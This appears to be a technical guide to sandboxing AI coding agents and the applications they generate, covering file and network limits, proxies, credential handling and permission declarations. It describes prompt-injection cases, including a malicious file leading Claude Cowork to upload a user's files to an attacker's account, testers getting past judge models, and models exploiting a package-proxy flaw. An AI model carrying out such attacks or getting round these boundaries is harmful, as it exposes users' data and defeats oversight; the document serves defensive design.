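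Users can narrow the rules. Anthropic gives a configuration that blocks the whole home folder and then reopens the current project. OpenAI's *Permissions* shows a profile that allows reading only from the paths common tools need, allows writing in chosen workspaces, and denies access to files ending in `.env`, which often contain passwords. A host builder has an advantage over the makers of a general coding agent because the builder knows what the expense application needs. The host can start with no access and add the Receipts folder, which is safer than starting with full access and trying to remember every sensitive location to block.

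Codex also takes into account whether the user can undo changes. It recommends write access in folders under version control and read-only access elsewhere. An ordinary Receipts folder would therefore start as read-only.

The products behave differently when the sandbox cannot start, for example because a component is missing. By default, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the command without a sandbox. Zed may do the same on Linux. Cursor asks the user before running the command, while Sandlock refuses to run if the kernel lacks the features it needs. Refusal is the right default for generated applications, because a program that nobody has read can access everything the user can if it runs without a sandbox. Claude Code can be set to refuse with `failIfUnavailable`.

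A sandbox can start without the intended rules. According to Anthropic, its separate sandbox runtime does not start if the settings file is invalid, but if the default file is missing, it starts with built-in rules. Those rules are strict, so the application will probably fail for no obvious reason.

### Parts of the agent outside the boundary

A boundary protects only against the processes inside it, and in many products those are only shell commands. Plaskett (2026) reviewed Claude Code, Cursor and Codex for the security company NCC Group in *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, and found that an agent's shell tool typically runs in the sandbox while other tools may not. Protection can also vary within a product. Claude's desktop application runs its Cowork feature in a virtual machine, but its Code feature apparently uses the same software as the command-line version, whose sandbox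 is off by default.

In Claude Code, hooks, MCP servers and the file tools all run outside the shell sandbox. Hooks are commands that run automatically at certain events, such as after every edit. MCP servers are programs that give the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. Zed's sandbox covers the terminal and web-fetching tools of its own agent. It does not cover extensions, the user's normal terminal, agents from other companies or language servers (programs that analyse code while someone edits it).

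Exceptions can widen these gaps over time. In Cursor, commands on an allowlist run outside the sandbox. When a command fails because of a restriction, the user can add it to that list with one click, and it runs without restrictions from then on. Claude Code can propose rerunning a failed command outside the sandbox, which normally requires the user's approval. An administrator can turn this option off.

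The expense application can run outside its boundary even if the software has no flaws. The host starts it under Landlock, but the user may later start the same file from a normal terminal, where it has all of the user's access. To prevent this, the host can give the user a launcher that always applies the boundary, and keep the program in a folder that the user has no reason to open.

Putting the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine closes most of these gaps. Anthropic considers the shell sandbox alone insufficient for agents that work unattended. But the agent's credentials are then in the same place as the code it generates. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs inside a development container with Codex's sandbox switched off, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including Codex's credentials. The generated application therefore needs a second boundary inside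 the first, or a separate container. However, when nested inside some containers, Claude Code's Linux sandbox works only in a mode that Anthropic describes as considerably weaker.

### Files that later act as configuration

Files outlast the process that wrote them. If a program outside the boundary later treats such a file as instructions, it follows them with its own access. A host should therefore never let files written inside the boundary become trusted configuration outside it.

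Many kinds of file can break this rule. A shell runs its start-up file whenever the user opens a terminal. Git can run hooks stored in a project. Editors read project settings, and agents read files of instructions and skills. Build scripts are harder to deal with because changing them can be part of the agent's job. Zed's documentation warns that an agent may alter a build file inside the sandbox and the user may later run it in an ordinary terminal.

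Products protect some of these files even inside writable folders. Zed does not let a sandboxed command write to Git's data, whatever else the user approves. The Seatbelt rules that Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland published for Cursor block changes to VS Code's settings, Git's hooks and most of Cursor's own configuration. They allow changes to Cursor's folders of rules, commands, skills and agents, so a user can ask the agent to write a new skill, but an agent under someone else's influence could also leave instructions there for later sessions.

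What a sandbox protects also depends on when it checks paths. On macOS, Anthropic's sandbox runtime checks its protected paths at every write, so it covers files and projects created during the session. On Linux, it builds the list of protected paths once, at launch, so a Git project that the agent later creates in a subfolder isn't protected. Anthropic therefore advises users to review anything created during an unattended session. Zed has the same limitation on Linux.

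The rule is easier to follow for the expense application because it has to produce only one file. The host can keep the program and its permission list in a folder that the application can read but not change, so that one run can't alter what the next run does or is allowed to do. The PDF library needs a writable folder during installation, but the host can make that folder read-only before the application starts. When the run ends, the host should take only the expected spreadsheet from the scratch folder and choose its filename. It should also accept only a format without macros, because the user's spreadsheet program runs outside the boundary and might execute them.

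### NVIDIA's recommended controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, wrote *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. The guidance classifies three controls as mandatory and six as recommended. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the expense application.

| Control | Status | For the expense application |
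|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known destinations | Mandatory | Allow only the exchange-rate server |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Allow only the scratch folder |
| Block writes to configuration files everywhere | Mandatory | Keep the program and its permission list read-only |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Allow the Receipts folder, the program and system libraries |
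| Put the editor and everything it starts inside the sandbox | Recommended | Cover the installer and any helper programs too |
| Use virtualization to separate the kernels | Recommended | Run the application in a small virtual machine |
| Ask the user each time an action would exceed the limits | Recommended | Do not let one approval cover later runs |
| Supply secrets only for the task that needs them | Recommended | Supply none |
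| Delete or rebuild the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Delete it after each run |

The guidance arranges file rules in tiers. An organisation first blocks its most sensitive paths, and users cannot override these blocks. The agent may then read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files. Specific exceptions come next, such as one login key that a task requires. Any other access needs the user's approval case by case.

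NVIDIA enforces these limits through the operating system rather than by inspecting commands. Its later post, *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, draws on six months of assessments in which the team regularly got around instructions in an agent's prompt and second models that judged its commands. The post recommends never placing a writable folder where another program will later execute its contents, which closely matches the rule about configuration. The posts report the experience of professional attackers but give no success rates, so they show which controls made attacks harder but not by how much.

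For the expense application, restricting reads should be mandatory too. NVIDIA's guidance is for coding agents, which often need files from outside the workspace. The expense application needs only one folder of documents, and the documents outside that folder are the most valuable data it could steal.

### Matching the boundary to the code, the data and the users

NVIDIA argues that the overhead of virtual machines is often modest compared with the time a model takes to respond, but Cursor's developers rejected them on macOS because of their start-up time and memory use. Much of this disagreement comes from the workload, since a coding agent on a laptop may run dozens of short commands a minute, whereas a host that starts one generated application can wait a fraction of a second.

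A separate kernel is useful mainly when somebody is likely to attack the shared one. Operating-system rules are enough to stop ordinary bugs and excessive file access, which rarely involve a kernel flaw. But a malicious library might include an attack on the kernel, and a damaged or malicious PDF might take over a legitimate library. On a server shared by strangers, one successful attack could expose everybody's data. Wang and Zheng, whose own product uses operating-system rules, recommend small virtual machines when the users of a machine may attack each other.

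The expense application combines code written by an agent, a library written by strangers and PDFs from many businesses, and it runs on a machine that holds private financial records. Operating-system rules that block file reads by default are a reasonable minimum. If the library is unfamiliar or the machine also holds valuable login keys, a small virtual machine containing only copies of the receipts is a better choice.

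| Whose code runs | Data nearby | Users on the machine | Suitable boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's code that only calculates or displays | Only what the host passes in | One | Sandboxed browser frame or WebAssembly |
| An agent's code with well-known libraries | Ordinary personal files | One | Operating-system rules, with reads closed by default |
| An agent's code with unfamiliar libraries or files from strangers | Login keys, financial or client records | One | Small virtual machine with copies of the needed files |
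| An unattended agent that installs packages | Source code and the agent's credentials | One | Virtual machine or container around the whole agent, with a second boundary around generated applications |
| Code from colleagues who trust each other | Shared project files | Several | A container for each person, with gVisor for added protection of the kernel |
| Code from people who do not trust each other | Other users' data | Many | A separate virtual machine for each user, deleted after use |

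## Limiting network access and protecting secrets

The Landlock rules for the expense application cover only files, so the application can still connect to any server. Some sandboxes also allow internet access by default. Google's Agent Sandbox for Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, uses gVisor and blocks local networks. But according to Aident's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*, Agent Sandbox permits connections to the public internet unless someone adds a network policy.

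### Why a sandbox needs both kinds of limit

Anthropic argues that file limits and network limits depend on each other. Code controlled by an attacker can send out any file it can read, such as the user's login keys, unless its network access is limited, and it can escape the sandbox and gain network access if its file access isn't limited too.

Limiting which files an application can read reduces the data that network limits have to protect. With file limits alone, a malicious PDF library could send the user's receipts to a stranger, but not the tax returns, because it couldn't open them. Anthropic's example of stolen login keys assumes that code in the sandbox can read most of the disk, as it can by default in Claude Code.

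With network limits alone, the library could read the tax returns but couldn't connect to the attacker's server. However, it could add a line to the user's shell start-up file, and the next terminal window would run that line with normal network access. Anthropic's argument therefore holds for the expense application in both directions.

Even with both limits, the finished spreadsheet could send data out when the user opens it, because its formulas or links can contact a web address. So besides refusing macros, the host should accept only numbers, text and simple formulas such as sums.

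### Sending all traffic through a proxy

A proxy is a program that makes network connections on behalf of other programs. Many programs use one if an environment variable such as `HTTPS_PROXY` gives its address, but a program can ignore the variable and connect directly. The host therefore has to remove the direct route as well. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes this design for containers and virtual machines, and Claude Code's sandbox uses a similar one. For the expense application it works as follows:

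1. The host starts the proxy outside the boundary and gives it an allowlist, which is a list of permitted destinations. The application cannot change this list.
2. The host starts the application without a network connection. On Linux, it can put the application in a separate network namespace, which has no link to the real network. On macOS, Seatbelt can block every connection except the one to the proxy.
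3. The host opens one channel from the application to the proxy.
4. The application asks the proxy to connect to `rates.example.com` on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.
5. The proxy compares the name and port with the allowlist and refuses the request if they are missing.
6. The proxy looks up the server's numerical address, checks that the address is acceptable, and connects to it.
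7. The proxy passes data between the application and the server.

If the PDF library tries to connect directly, it gets an error such as "Network is unreachable". Legitimate software can fail in the same way. Anthropic warns that most database drivers and some other tools can't connect from Claude Code's sandbox, even to an allowed server, because they ignore the proxy settings. The `fetch` function in Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, also ignores them by default. As with blocked files, the host should tell the agent why the connection failed. Otherwise, the agent might rewrite working code.

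The host must also decide what to do when the application requests a destination that isn't on the list. Claude Code normally asks the user, and answering "Yes" allows that destination for the rest of the session. In the mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code allows unlisted destinations unless a setting such as `strictAllowlist` forbids them. The expense application has one known destination, so its host can refuse all others.

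### What permission for a domain covers

An allowlist entry for `rates.example.com` restricts where the application can connect, but not what data it sends, which account it uses or what it asks the server to do. In Claude Code, an entry without a port number allows every port on that server.

Anthropic's Cowork allowed connections to `api.anthropic.com`, which the product needs to work. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) describes how the security company Prompt Armor used this permission to extract a user's files. A malicious file contained instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Claude uploaded the user's files to that account. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on its list of allowed destinations.

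Anthropic now regards an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" that covers every function available at the address. It added a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that forwards requests to Anthropic only if they carry the session token issued to that machine. The check had to happen on the user's side because Anthropic's servers cannot tell a Cowork request apart from any other customer's request.

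For the expense application, the builder should find out who could receive data through `rates.example.com`. If the server only returns exchange rates, a malicious library could still include receipt details in its requests, but normally only the server's operator would receive them. If the server also stores files for its customers, anyone with an account there could collect the data.

Shared hosting makes it harder to decide which domains to allow. Thousands of unrelated people can publish and receive data through the same code-hosting site or cloud storage service, and Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as `github.com` can let data leak out. Allowing one customer's subdomain is safer than allowing the whole service with a wildcard, but some services distinguish customers only by the path after the domain, which a simple allowlist doesn't check.

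The exchange-rate server can also redirect the application to another address. The application then has to make a new request, which the proxy should check like any other. A proxy that follows redirects itself must repeat the check for each one. But an allowed service that fetches web pages on request connects from its own network, where the host's proxy can't check the connection. Anthropic's fix for Cowork therefore also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

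#### Name lookup and local services

Looking up a domain name can itself reveal data, because the query may reach a server that the domain's owner runs. NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through trusted servers. In the proxy design, the application doesn't need to look up names, because the proxy does so after checking the allowlist.

An allowed name can also resolve to an address on the user's own machine. Programs there often accept local requests without a password, and many cloud servers have a local metadata service that can supply credentials. Claude Code's proxy refuses an allowed name if it resolves only to local addresses, unless the user has listed those addresses. According to Anthropic, versions before 2.1.284 connected to whatever address the name resolved to. The current version still permits an allowed name that resolves to an address on a private company network. The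 expense application has no reason to connect to such a network, so its host can refuse private addresses too. The proxy should then connect to the address it checked, because a second lookup might return a different one.

#### Encrypted traffic

Web traffic normally uses TLS, an encryption protocol that hides the content of a connection from anyone between the two ends. An ordinary proxy receives the server's name from the application and passes on encrypted data, so it can't check the path, the account or the content. Large content networks also serve many websites from the same machines, so the site that receives the request may not be the one the proxy approved. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* lists this among the attacks its own sandbox does not stop.

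A proxy that decrypts traffic can inspect each request, so it could allow the expense application to request only the page with exchange rates and reject uploads. The application has to trust the proxy's certificate, and some programs won't accept it. A proxy can also decrypt traffic without making these checks. Claude Code, for example, has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic to insert credentials but doesn't filter the content.

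A more capable proxy has more code that can fail. In Anthropic's experience, established components such as gVisor and seccomp were dependable, while its own allowlist proxy failed. A host builder should therefore start from a widely used proxy, such as Envoy or Squid, and write as little new code as possible.

### Three ways to handle credentials

So far, the expense application needs no credentials. Suppose the user switches to a paid exchange-rate service that requires an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer. The host could give the application the key in an environment variable, replace the key with a short-lived token, or keep the key in the proxy.

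| Method | What a faulty application could read | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | The key itself | Use the key for everything it permits, and reveal it to others, who can use it until someone cancels it |
| Short-lived limited token | The token | Use the token for its permitted tasks, and reveal it to others, who can use it until it expires |
| Proxy that adds the key | Only a placeholder | Make any request that the proxy accepts, using the user's account, until the run ends |

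#### Environment variables

Environment variables are convenient because most software already reads keys from them. NVIDIA considers them reasonable when only the developer's own code runs in a container, but insecure when the container runs arbitrary code. Every part of the application can read them, including any PDF library it uses.

According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands in Claude Code inherit the host's environment variables by default, including any credentials they contain. Users can list variables to remove, but Claude Code has no built-in list, so any variable they forget remains available to the commands. NVIDIA recommends starting with an empty set of credentials, which avoids this problem.

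Network limits reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. When such limits stopped NVIDIA's testers from sending secrets out directly, the testers could often persuade the agent to reveal them in the chat. The expense application could expose its key without an attacker, by printing it in an error message that the host passes to the agent. The agent may also have network access that the application lacks. In Claude Code, for example, the sandbox's allowlist does not apply to the agent's own tool for fetching web pages.

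#### Short-lived limited tokens

A token broker is a service outside the boundary that holds the permanent credential and issues temporary ones. Suppose the broker issues a token that can only read exchange rates and lasts for an hour. If the application finishes after two minutes, a stolen copy of the token would work for another 58 minutes unless the host revokes it. NVIDIA recommends revoking each token as soon as the task is complete. Cowork also gives its virtual machine a token with limited rights for each session, and revoking that token doesn't affect the user's own credentials.

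This method depends on which credentials the service offers. If the exchange-rate company offers only a permanent key with full rights, the broker cannot issue a more limited one.

#### Adding the credential in the proxy

In one design, the application receives a placeholder instead of a secret key. It sends the placeholder with its request to a proxy, which decrypts the request, checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the key and forwards the request over an encrypted connection. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes such a system for its Hermes agent. An attacker who takes over the sandbox gets only placeholders, which don't work without the proxy. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a variation in which the application sends a request without a placeholder, and code outside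 the sandbox adds the credential.

Claude Code calls its version masking. If the proxy isn't set up to decrypt traffic, the server receives the placeholder and rejects it, so the failure doesn't expose the key. Two other defaults are less cautious:

- Unless the user names the servers that may receive a key, the proxy inserts it into requests to every allowed server.
- When the user masks only part of a credentials file and the search pattern finds nothing, sandboxed commands may be able to read the real file.

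Replacing a placeholder isn't enough for services that need a signature. Amazon's cloud service, for example, requires the client to sign the contents of each request with its secret key. Claude Code's proxy signs these requests again with the real key, but it cannot do this for some kinds, such as streaming uploads.

Hiding a key does not limit what the application can do with it. With the exchange-rate key, a faulty loop could use up the user's paid quota. If the proxy held the key to the user's email account, a malicious library could send messages to anyone without reading the key. The proxy should therefore check the request as well as the destination. The web version of Claude Code does this for Git. Before its proxy attaches the user's real token, it checks, for example, that the agent is sending changes only to the permitted branch.

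For the paid exchange-rate service, the best arrangement is a key with few rights, stored in a proxy that accepts only requests for rates. A spending limit, if the service offers one, also keeps a faulty loop from running up a large bill.

### Separate policies for installing and running

The agent needs a package server to install the PDF library, but the finished application doesn't. If one policy covered both installing the library and running the application, the library could contact the package server while it had access to the receipts. The host should instead use a separate sandbox for each step.

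| | Installing the PDF library | Running the expense application |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed destinations | `pypi.org:443` and `files.pythonhosted.org:443` | `rates.example.com:443` |
| Any other destination | Refuse | Refuse |
| Local and private addresses | Refuse | Refuse |
| User's files | None | Receipts folder, read-only |
| Writable folders | Package folder and temporary files | Scratch folder |
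| Credentials | None | None, or a placeholder for the exchange-rate key |

The two package addresses, which Docker Workshop uses in an example policy, belong to the main public collection of Python packages. During installation, the library's code can contact the package server but cannot read the receipts. When the application runs, the library can read the receipts but can contact only the exchange-rate server. This separation works only if the host stops every process started during installation before it starts the application.

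The installation policy also blocks packages from arbitrary web addresses, as NVIDIA recommends. The permitted packages aren't necessarily trustworthy, because strangers can publish on the public server. NVIDIA advises using only validated package repositories, and an organisation could run its own server of packages it has checked. That server would also need protection. According to Aident, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that models had exploited a vulnerability in a package proxy inside a restricted sandbox.

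Some libraries download extra files, such as data for recognising text in scanned pages, on first use. That download fails under the running policy. The agent should trigger it during installation, perhaps by processing a made-up receipt, rather than add another destination to that policy.

Current agents support parts of this separation. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *The frontier labs just made agent egress control official* (Daljeet, 2026), Codex blocks internet access by default while the agent works. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions. The agent can name the servers that a single command needs, and if the reviewer approves, Claude Code allows access to them only for that command while it runs. An installation command could therefore reach the package server without giving the application access to it. But the file rules don't change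 with the command, so the installer could still read the receipts if the sandbox's general rules allow it.

The host could go further and remove the application's network access entirely. Before each run, the host would download a table of daily exchange rates into a folder that the application can read. A malicious library would then be unable to send receipt details even to the exchange-rate server, and the application would not need a key. The table would have to cover every date and currency in the receipts, so this works better for a year's rates in common currencies than for unpredictable requests.

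An empty allowlist should block all network connections, but a builder shouldn't assume that it does. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in the software behind Claude Code's sandbox that let sandboxed code make outside connections when the policy contained no allowed domains. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 0.0.16. A host can guard against this kind of error by attempting a harmless connection from inside the sandbox before the first run and refusing to start the application if the connection succeeds.

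## Declaring permissions and making the declaration binding

So far, the host builder has written every rule for the expense application by hand. That works for one program with known needs, but a host that starts different generated applications every day needs a machine-readable list of what each one may reach. A capability declaration for the expense application could look like this:

```yaml
- resource: files
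  operation: read
  scope: Receipts/
  purpose: find the amounts, dates and currencies
  duration: one run
- resource: network
  operation: connect
  scope: rates.example.com:443
  purpose: fetch exchange rates
  duration: one run
- resource: files
  operation: write
  scope: scratch/
  purpose: prepare the spreadsheet
  duration: one run
```

The resource is the kind of thing the application uses, and the operation is what the application does with it. The first entry lets the application read receipts but not change or delete them. The network entry has "connect" rather than "download" because a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can't prevent uploads.

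The scope limits an entry to one folder or server. The host should convert `Receipts/` to a full path before anyone approves it, because a relative path can refer to a different folder if the application starts in another directory.

The purpose field is for human readers. The kernel can detect that the application opens a receipt but not why, so no boundary can enforce this field. It still helps a reader notice an entry that doesn't fit, such as microphone access "to prepare the spreadsheet". The duration field determines when access ends, in this case when the application's last process stops.

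The host refuses everything else, apart from the system libraries and program files that the application needs in order to start.

### What a list of permissions changes

Permission lists that look alike can have very different effects. A restricting list sets an upper limit, because some mechanism blocks everything not on it. A requesting list only shows the host or the user which permissions a program requests. A list that removes prompts names the actions the host will no longer ask about, but all other actions remain possible.

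Suppose the PDF library tries to contact a second server that isn't on the list. If the list restricts access, the connection fails. If it only requests access and there is no boundary, the connection succeeds. If it removes prompts, the host asks the user when the connection goes through one of the agent's tools, but not when a running application opens the connection itself.

Four current formats show the differences:

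| Format | Who writes the list | What an entry can specify | Access missing from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android manifest | The app's developer | Kinds of access, such as camera, contacts or internet | Android refuses it |
| Deno permission flags | Whoever starts the program | Folders, servers, environment variables, programs | Deno refuses it or asks in the terminal |
| MCP Apps metadata | The developer of the MCP server | Web domains, and a few devices and browser features | The browser blocks it |
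| `allowed-tools` in agent skills | The skill's author | The agent's tools | Still available, with the usual prompts |

An Android app requests permissions in its manifest and can't obtain a protected permission that the manifest lacks. Listing a sensitive permission, such as location, only allows the app to ask the user for it while running. The entries are coarse. For example, a single internet permission covers every server, and Android grants it at installation without asking the user.

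Deno, which runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs, accepts much narrower entries. The expense application's declaration would become this command:

```
deno run --no-prompt --allow-read=Receipts,scratch \
  --allow-write=scratch --allow-net=rates.example.com:443 expenses.ts
```

The application needs read as well as write access to the scratch folder because Deno requires both to rename a file. Deno's limits apply only to code that Deno runs. If the user allows the application to start a PDF converter, the converter runs with the user's full access, so the host still needs an operating-system boundary around both the application and the converter.

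MCP Apps is an extension of the Model Context Protocol that lets an MCP server supply an interface, which the host shows in a sandboxed frame inside the chat. The server lists the domains the interface has to contact, and the host turns this list into a content security policy, a set of rules that the browser enforces. The host may restrict the list further but must not add domains to it, and if the list is missing, the interface can't contact any outside server. However, the interface can also send the host requests to call the MCP server's tools, and the list doesn't limit what those tools do.

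A skill is a folder containing instructions for an agent and often scripts for it to run. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness* that the skill format's `allowed-tools` field looks like a limit on which tools the agent can use, but it only pre-approves the tools listed. In Claude Code, the agent can use those tools without asking the user, and every other tool remains available, so a short list doesn't mean that a skill is harmless.

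### Who writes the declaration

The agent can easily write a declaration, because it knows the user's request and has just written the code. But an instruction planted in a receipt could influence both the code and the declaration, so the two might match and still serve an attacker.

Models write poor policies even without an attacker. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) compares its system with Progent, in which a model writes a policy for each task. On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, agents using GPT-4o and facing no attacks completed 68.04% of the tasks under Progent's policies and 78.35% under policies that Suresh and Gao had prepared in advance. The generated policies often allowed only the values that the model had expected, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values.

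People can write more careful declarations, but it takes time. For *Securing AI Agent Execution* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025), two researchers each wrote declarations for 24 MCP servers, which took each of them eight hours, or 20 minutes per server. That much time is reasonable for software with thousands of users but not for an expense application that runs for two minutes.

Code analysis, by a program or a second model, can find access that the application uses only in rare cases, but it can miss access that the code conceals. Bühler and colleagues show a malicious map server that builds the attacker's address from a list of character codes at runtime, so the address never appears as text in the source.

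A test run has the opposite weakness, because it shows only what the application did during that run. Pandey and colleagues found evidence in the files that half of their skills could run shell commands, but when they ran the skills in a sandbox, they recorded shell use in only about one in twelve. If the expense application's test receipts include no scanned pages, the test won't show that the PDF library starts a converter for scans.

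The agent that generates an application can also draft its permission declaration, and a separate analysis of the code can look for missing and unnecessary entries. A test run with made-up receipts can then reveal some of what both missed. These steps don't have to be perfect if the host enforces the declaration, because a missing entry then causes an error message instead of unapproved access.

### AgentBound

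AgentBound, built by Bühler and colleagues, applies Android's approach to MCP servers. Each server's declaration contains a short description of the server and a list of permissions from a fixed vocabulary, such as reading files, reading environment variables, running commands and making outgoing connections. These permissions are general, so when the server first runs, the user has to narrow "read files" to a folder and "outgoing connections" to an address. If the agent requests a kind of access that the declaration doesn't list, AgentBound stops the run.

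AgentBound then starts the server in a Docker container that contains only the approved folders and environment variables. It installs the server's package, then looks up the IP addresses of the approved hosts and blocks connections to all others. This is simpler than a proxy but less precise, because several websites can share an address and an address can change during a long session. Also, any code that runs during installation runs before the network limits apply. The prototype controls files, environment variables and connections, but not yet devices or the clipboard.

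Bühler and colleagues automatically generated declarations for 296 of the most popular MCP servers, once with their own vocabulary and once with Android's. For each declaration, a smaller model read the server's code and documentation five times, and a larger model merged the five drafts. The models cost $99.25 in total, or about 17 cents per declaration, which would be affordable even for an application that runs once.

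The researchers sent declarations to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% of them didn't reply. The reported percentages correspond to 17 acceptances, 4 rejections and 4 discussions that were still open. The 80.9% accuracy figure is the 17 acceptances divided by the 21 acceptances and rejections, so it leaves out the open discussions as well as the developers who didn't reply. Developers who reply may also differ from those who don't.

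Agreement was higher with the declarations that the two researchers wrote by hand: the generated versions matched them on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions, or 96.4%. But many of those decisions are easy, because most servers need only a few of the possible permissions. Only 28 of the 48 declarations matched completely, and 23 of the 29 differences were permissions that the generated version had left out. If such a declaration were enforced, the server would fail at some point, perhaps only when somebody used a rare feature.

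In security tests, AgentBound blocked servers that tried to steal login keys or contact unapproved addresses. It couldn't stop a time server whose description told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different tool. The transfer tool used only its approved access to send the cryptocurrency to the attacker's account. AgentBound also can't detect a weather server that always reports rain, just as no boundary can detect false totals in the expense spreadsheet.

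### SkillGuard

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies declarations to skills. Each entry contains a capability, such as reading a file, and one of three effects: allow, confirm or deny. It can also contain constraints, such as requiring that files be inside the current project. If an action needs confirmation, the user can allow it once, allow it for the session or refuse. A session approval keeps the constraints of the original entry, so approving a file operation inside the project doesn't give access to the rest of the disk.

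SkillGuard checks each tool call before the agent's host executes it. A shell command may start a script that has other effects, so a second model reads both the command and the script and predicts which capabilities they need. If the prediction includes a capability that the declaration lacks, SkillGuard can block the command. But if the model overlooks a capability, SkillGuard does not stop the script once it is running.

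Pan and colleagues tested the system on 50 skills with three coding agents, using one set of obvious attacks and another set that blended into a skill's ordinary instructions.

| | Without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Blended attacks that succeeded | 35.3% | 20.7% |
| Obvious attacks that succeeded | 36.7% | 18.0% |
| Legitimate tasks completed, all agents | 87.1% | 80.6% |
| Legitimate tasks completed, Codex only | 97.6% | 78.0% |

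The researchers approved every confirmation request for a declared permission, so an attentive user might have stopped more attacks. But the test also favored SkillGuard, because the researchers wrote each declaration from the safe version of a skill and then added the attack. A malicious author would write both and could declare the network access that the attack needs. An agent under an attacker's influence could do the same for the expense application.

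Many of the remaining attacks needed only the declared permissions. One made an email skill forward every message in the inbox to an outside address, which required only the permissions for sending ordinary email. Limiting which addresses the skill could send to would have stopped it. Another attack replaced politically sensitive words in a document, which no limit on file access would have prevented because the skill was meant to edit that document.

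### Under-declaration and over-declaration

A declaration can omit something the application does (under-declaration) or include access the application doesn't use (over-declaration). A host can measure under-declaration by recording the effects of a run and calculating how many of them the declaration covers.

Suppose the expense application declares its three effects, but a monitored run shows five. It reads the Receipts folder, connects to the exchange-rate server and writes to the scratch folder, as declared. It also starts a converter for scanned pages and writes a cache to the user's home folder. The declaration covers

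3 ÷ 5 = 60%

of the observed effects, and the other two are under-declared.

A declaration that requests all files, servers and programs would reach 100% coverage, so the host also has to count the declared entries that the application doesn't use. If the expense application had also declared the microphone, coverage would still be 60%, but one of its four entries would be unnecessary. Both numbers depend on how specific the entries are. An entry for "internet" covers a connection to an attacker's server, but an entry for `rates.example.com` doesn't.

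#### A study of 6,309 skill listings

To compare declarations with contents, Pandey and colleagues collected 6,309 listings from two skill marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, between July and August 2026. Software could read the headers of 6,061 listings, and only 770 of those (12.7%) declared any tools in `allowed-tools`.

| Among the 770 listings with a declaration | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
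| Only understated what the files could do | 300 | 39% |
| Only overstated it | 147 | 19% |
| Understated one kind of access and overstated another | 157 | 20% |
| Matched | 166 | 22% |

Of the declarations, 59% understated at least one kind of access and 39% overstated at least one. Skill authors tended to leave out shell commands and network connections, and to list file reading when the skill didn't need it. The comparison excluded credentials and environment variables because the format has no way to declare them. On ClawHub, 88% of declarations understated something, compared with 31% on skillsmp.

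"Understated" is slightly harsh, because the format doesn't require a complete list of tools. An author may leave out the shell so that the agent keeps asking before it runs a command. Overstating can do more direct harm, since it removes prompts for tools the skill doesn't need.

The figures are also less exact than they look. The sample deliberately left out the most popular and the unused skills, so it doesn't represent either marketplace, and one publisher accounts for 266 listings. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5 for most listings, judged what each skill could do, and there was no independent set of correct answers to check its judgements against. Three of the five researchers work for Metano Labs, which built and operates the scanner, and the other two are at Purdue University and a company called VulNow. The paper discloses this interest, but the full scan results aren't public.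 Even if the model made a fair number of errors, it would still be true that few authors declare anything and that most of the lists they do provide don't match the files, but the exact figure of 59% might be wrong.

#### Why enforcement changes the error

Earlier studies of Android apps, browser extensions and voice-assistant skills mostly found the opposite problem, with developers requesting more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. If an Android developer forgets a permission, the feature fails and the developer notices at once. An unnecessary permission causes no error, so it can stay in the manifest for years. If an agent skill's developer forgets to list shell access, the skill works anyway and nobody has a reason to correct the list.

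Declarations are therefore likely to grow once a host starts enforcing them. With SkillGuard, Codex failed eight of the 40 tasks that it had completed without it, and the obvious fix would be to add permissions, which an agent can do within seconds. If the expense application fails with "permission denied" in the home folder, the agent might add the whole home folder to the declaration instead of moving the library's cache to the scratch folder. The host can make this less likely by suggesting a narrower alternative in the error message, and it should treat every added entry as a new request.

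### Checking the code before it runs

A declaration kept separate from the code can always differ from it. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), built for the programming language Scala, avoids this by making the available functions the list of permissions. When a program needs something from the model, the model writes a piece of code, and the compiler checks all of it before any of it runs. The code can use only the variables and functions that exist at that point in the program.

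For the expense application, the host could supply one function each for reading a receipt, fetching a rate and saving the spreadsheet. If the generated code calls a function for sending email, the compiler rejects it because the host supplied no such function. The model receives the error message and tries again.

The compiler accepts or rejects the code as a whole, so no part of a rejected program runs. In one example, the generated code subtracts 50 from an account balance of 100 and then returns text where the program expects a number. A language that finds such errors only at runtime would change the balance before detecting the error. LACUNA rejects the code before it runs, so the balance stays at 100.

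The compiler can also enforce how long a permission lasts. With Scala's optional capture checking, it tracks which values give access to files or other resources. If a block of code has temporary file access and returns a function that would read files later, the compiler rejects the code because the access would outlast the block.

This protection has gaps. Scala programs can look up functions by name while they run, or start a separate program, and neither requires permission unless the host turns on Scala's safe mode. The compiler also doesn't limit memory or running time. The host should therefore keep the operating-system boundary underneath. The PDF library would also need a version that works under these rules.

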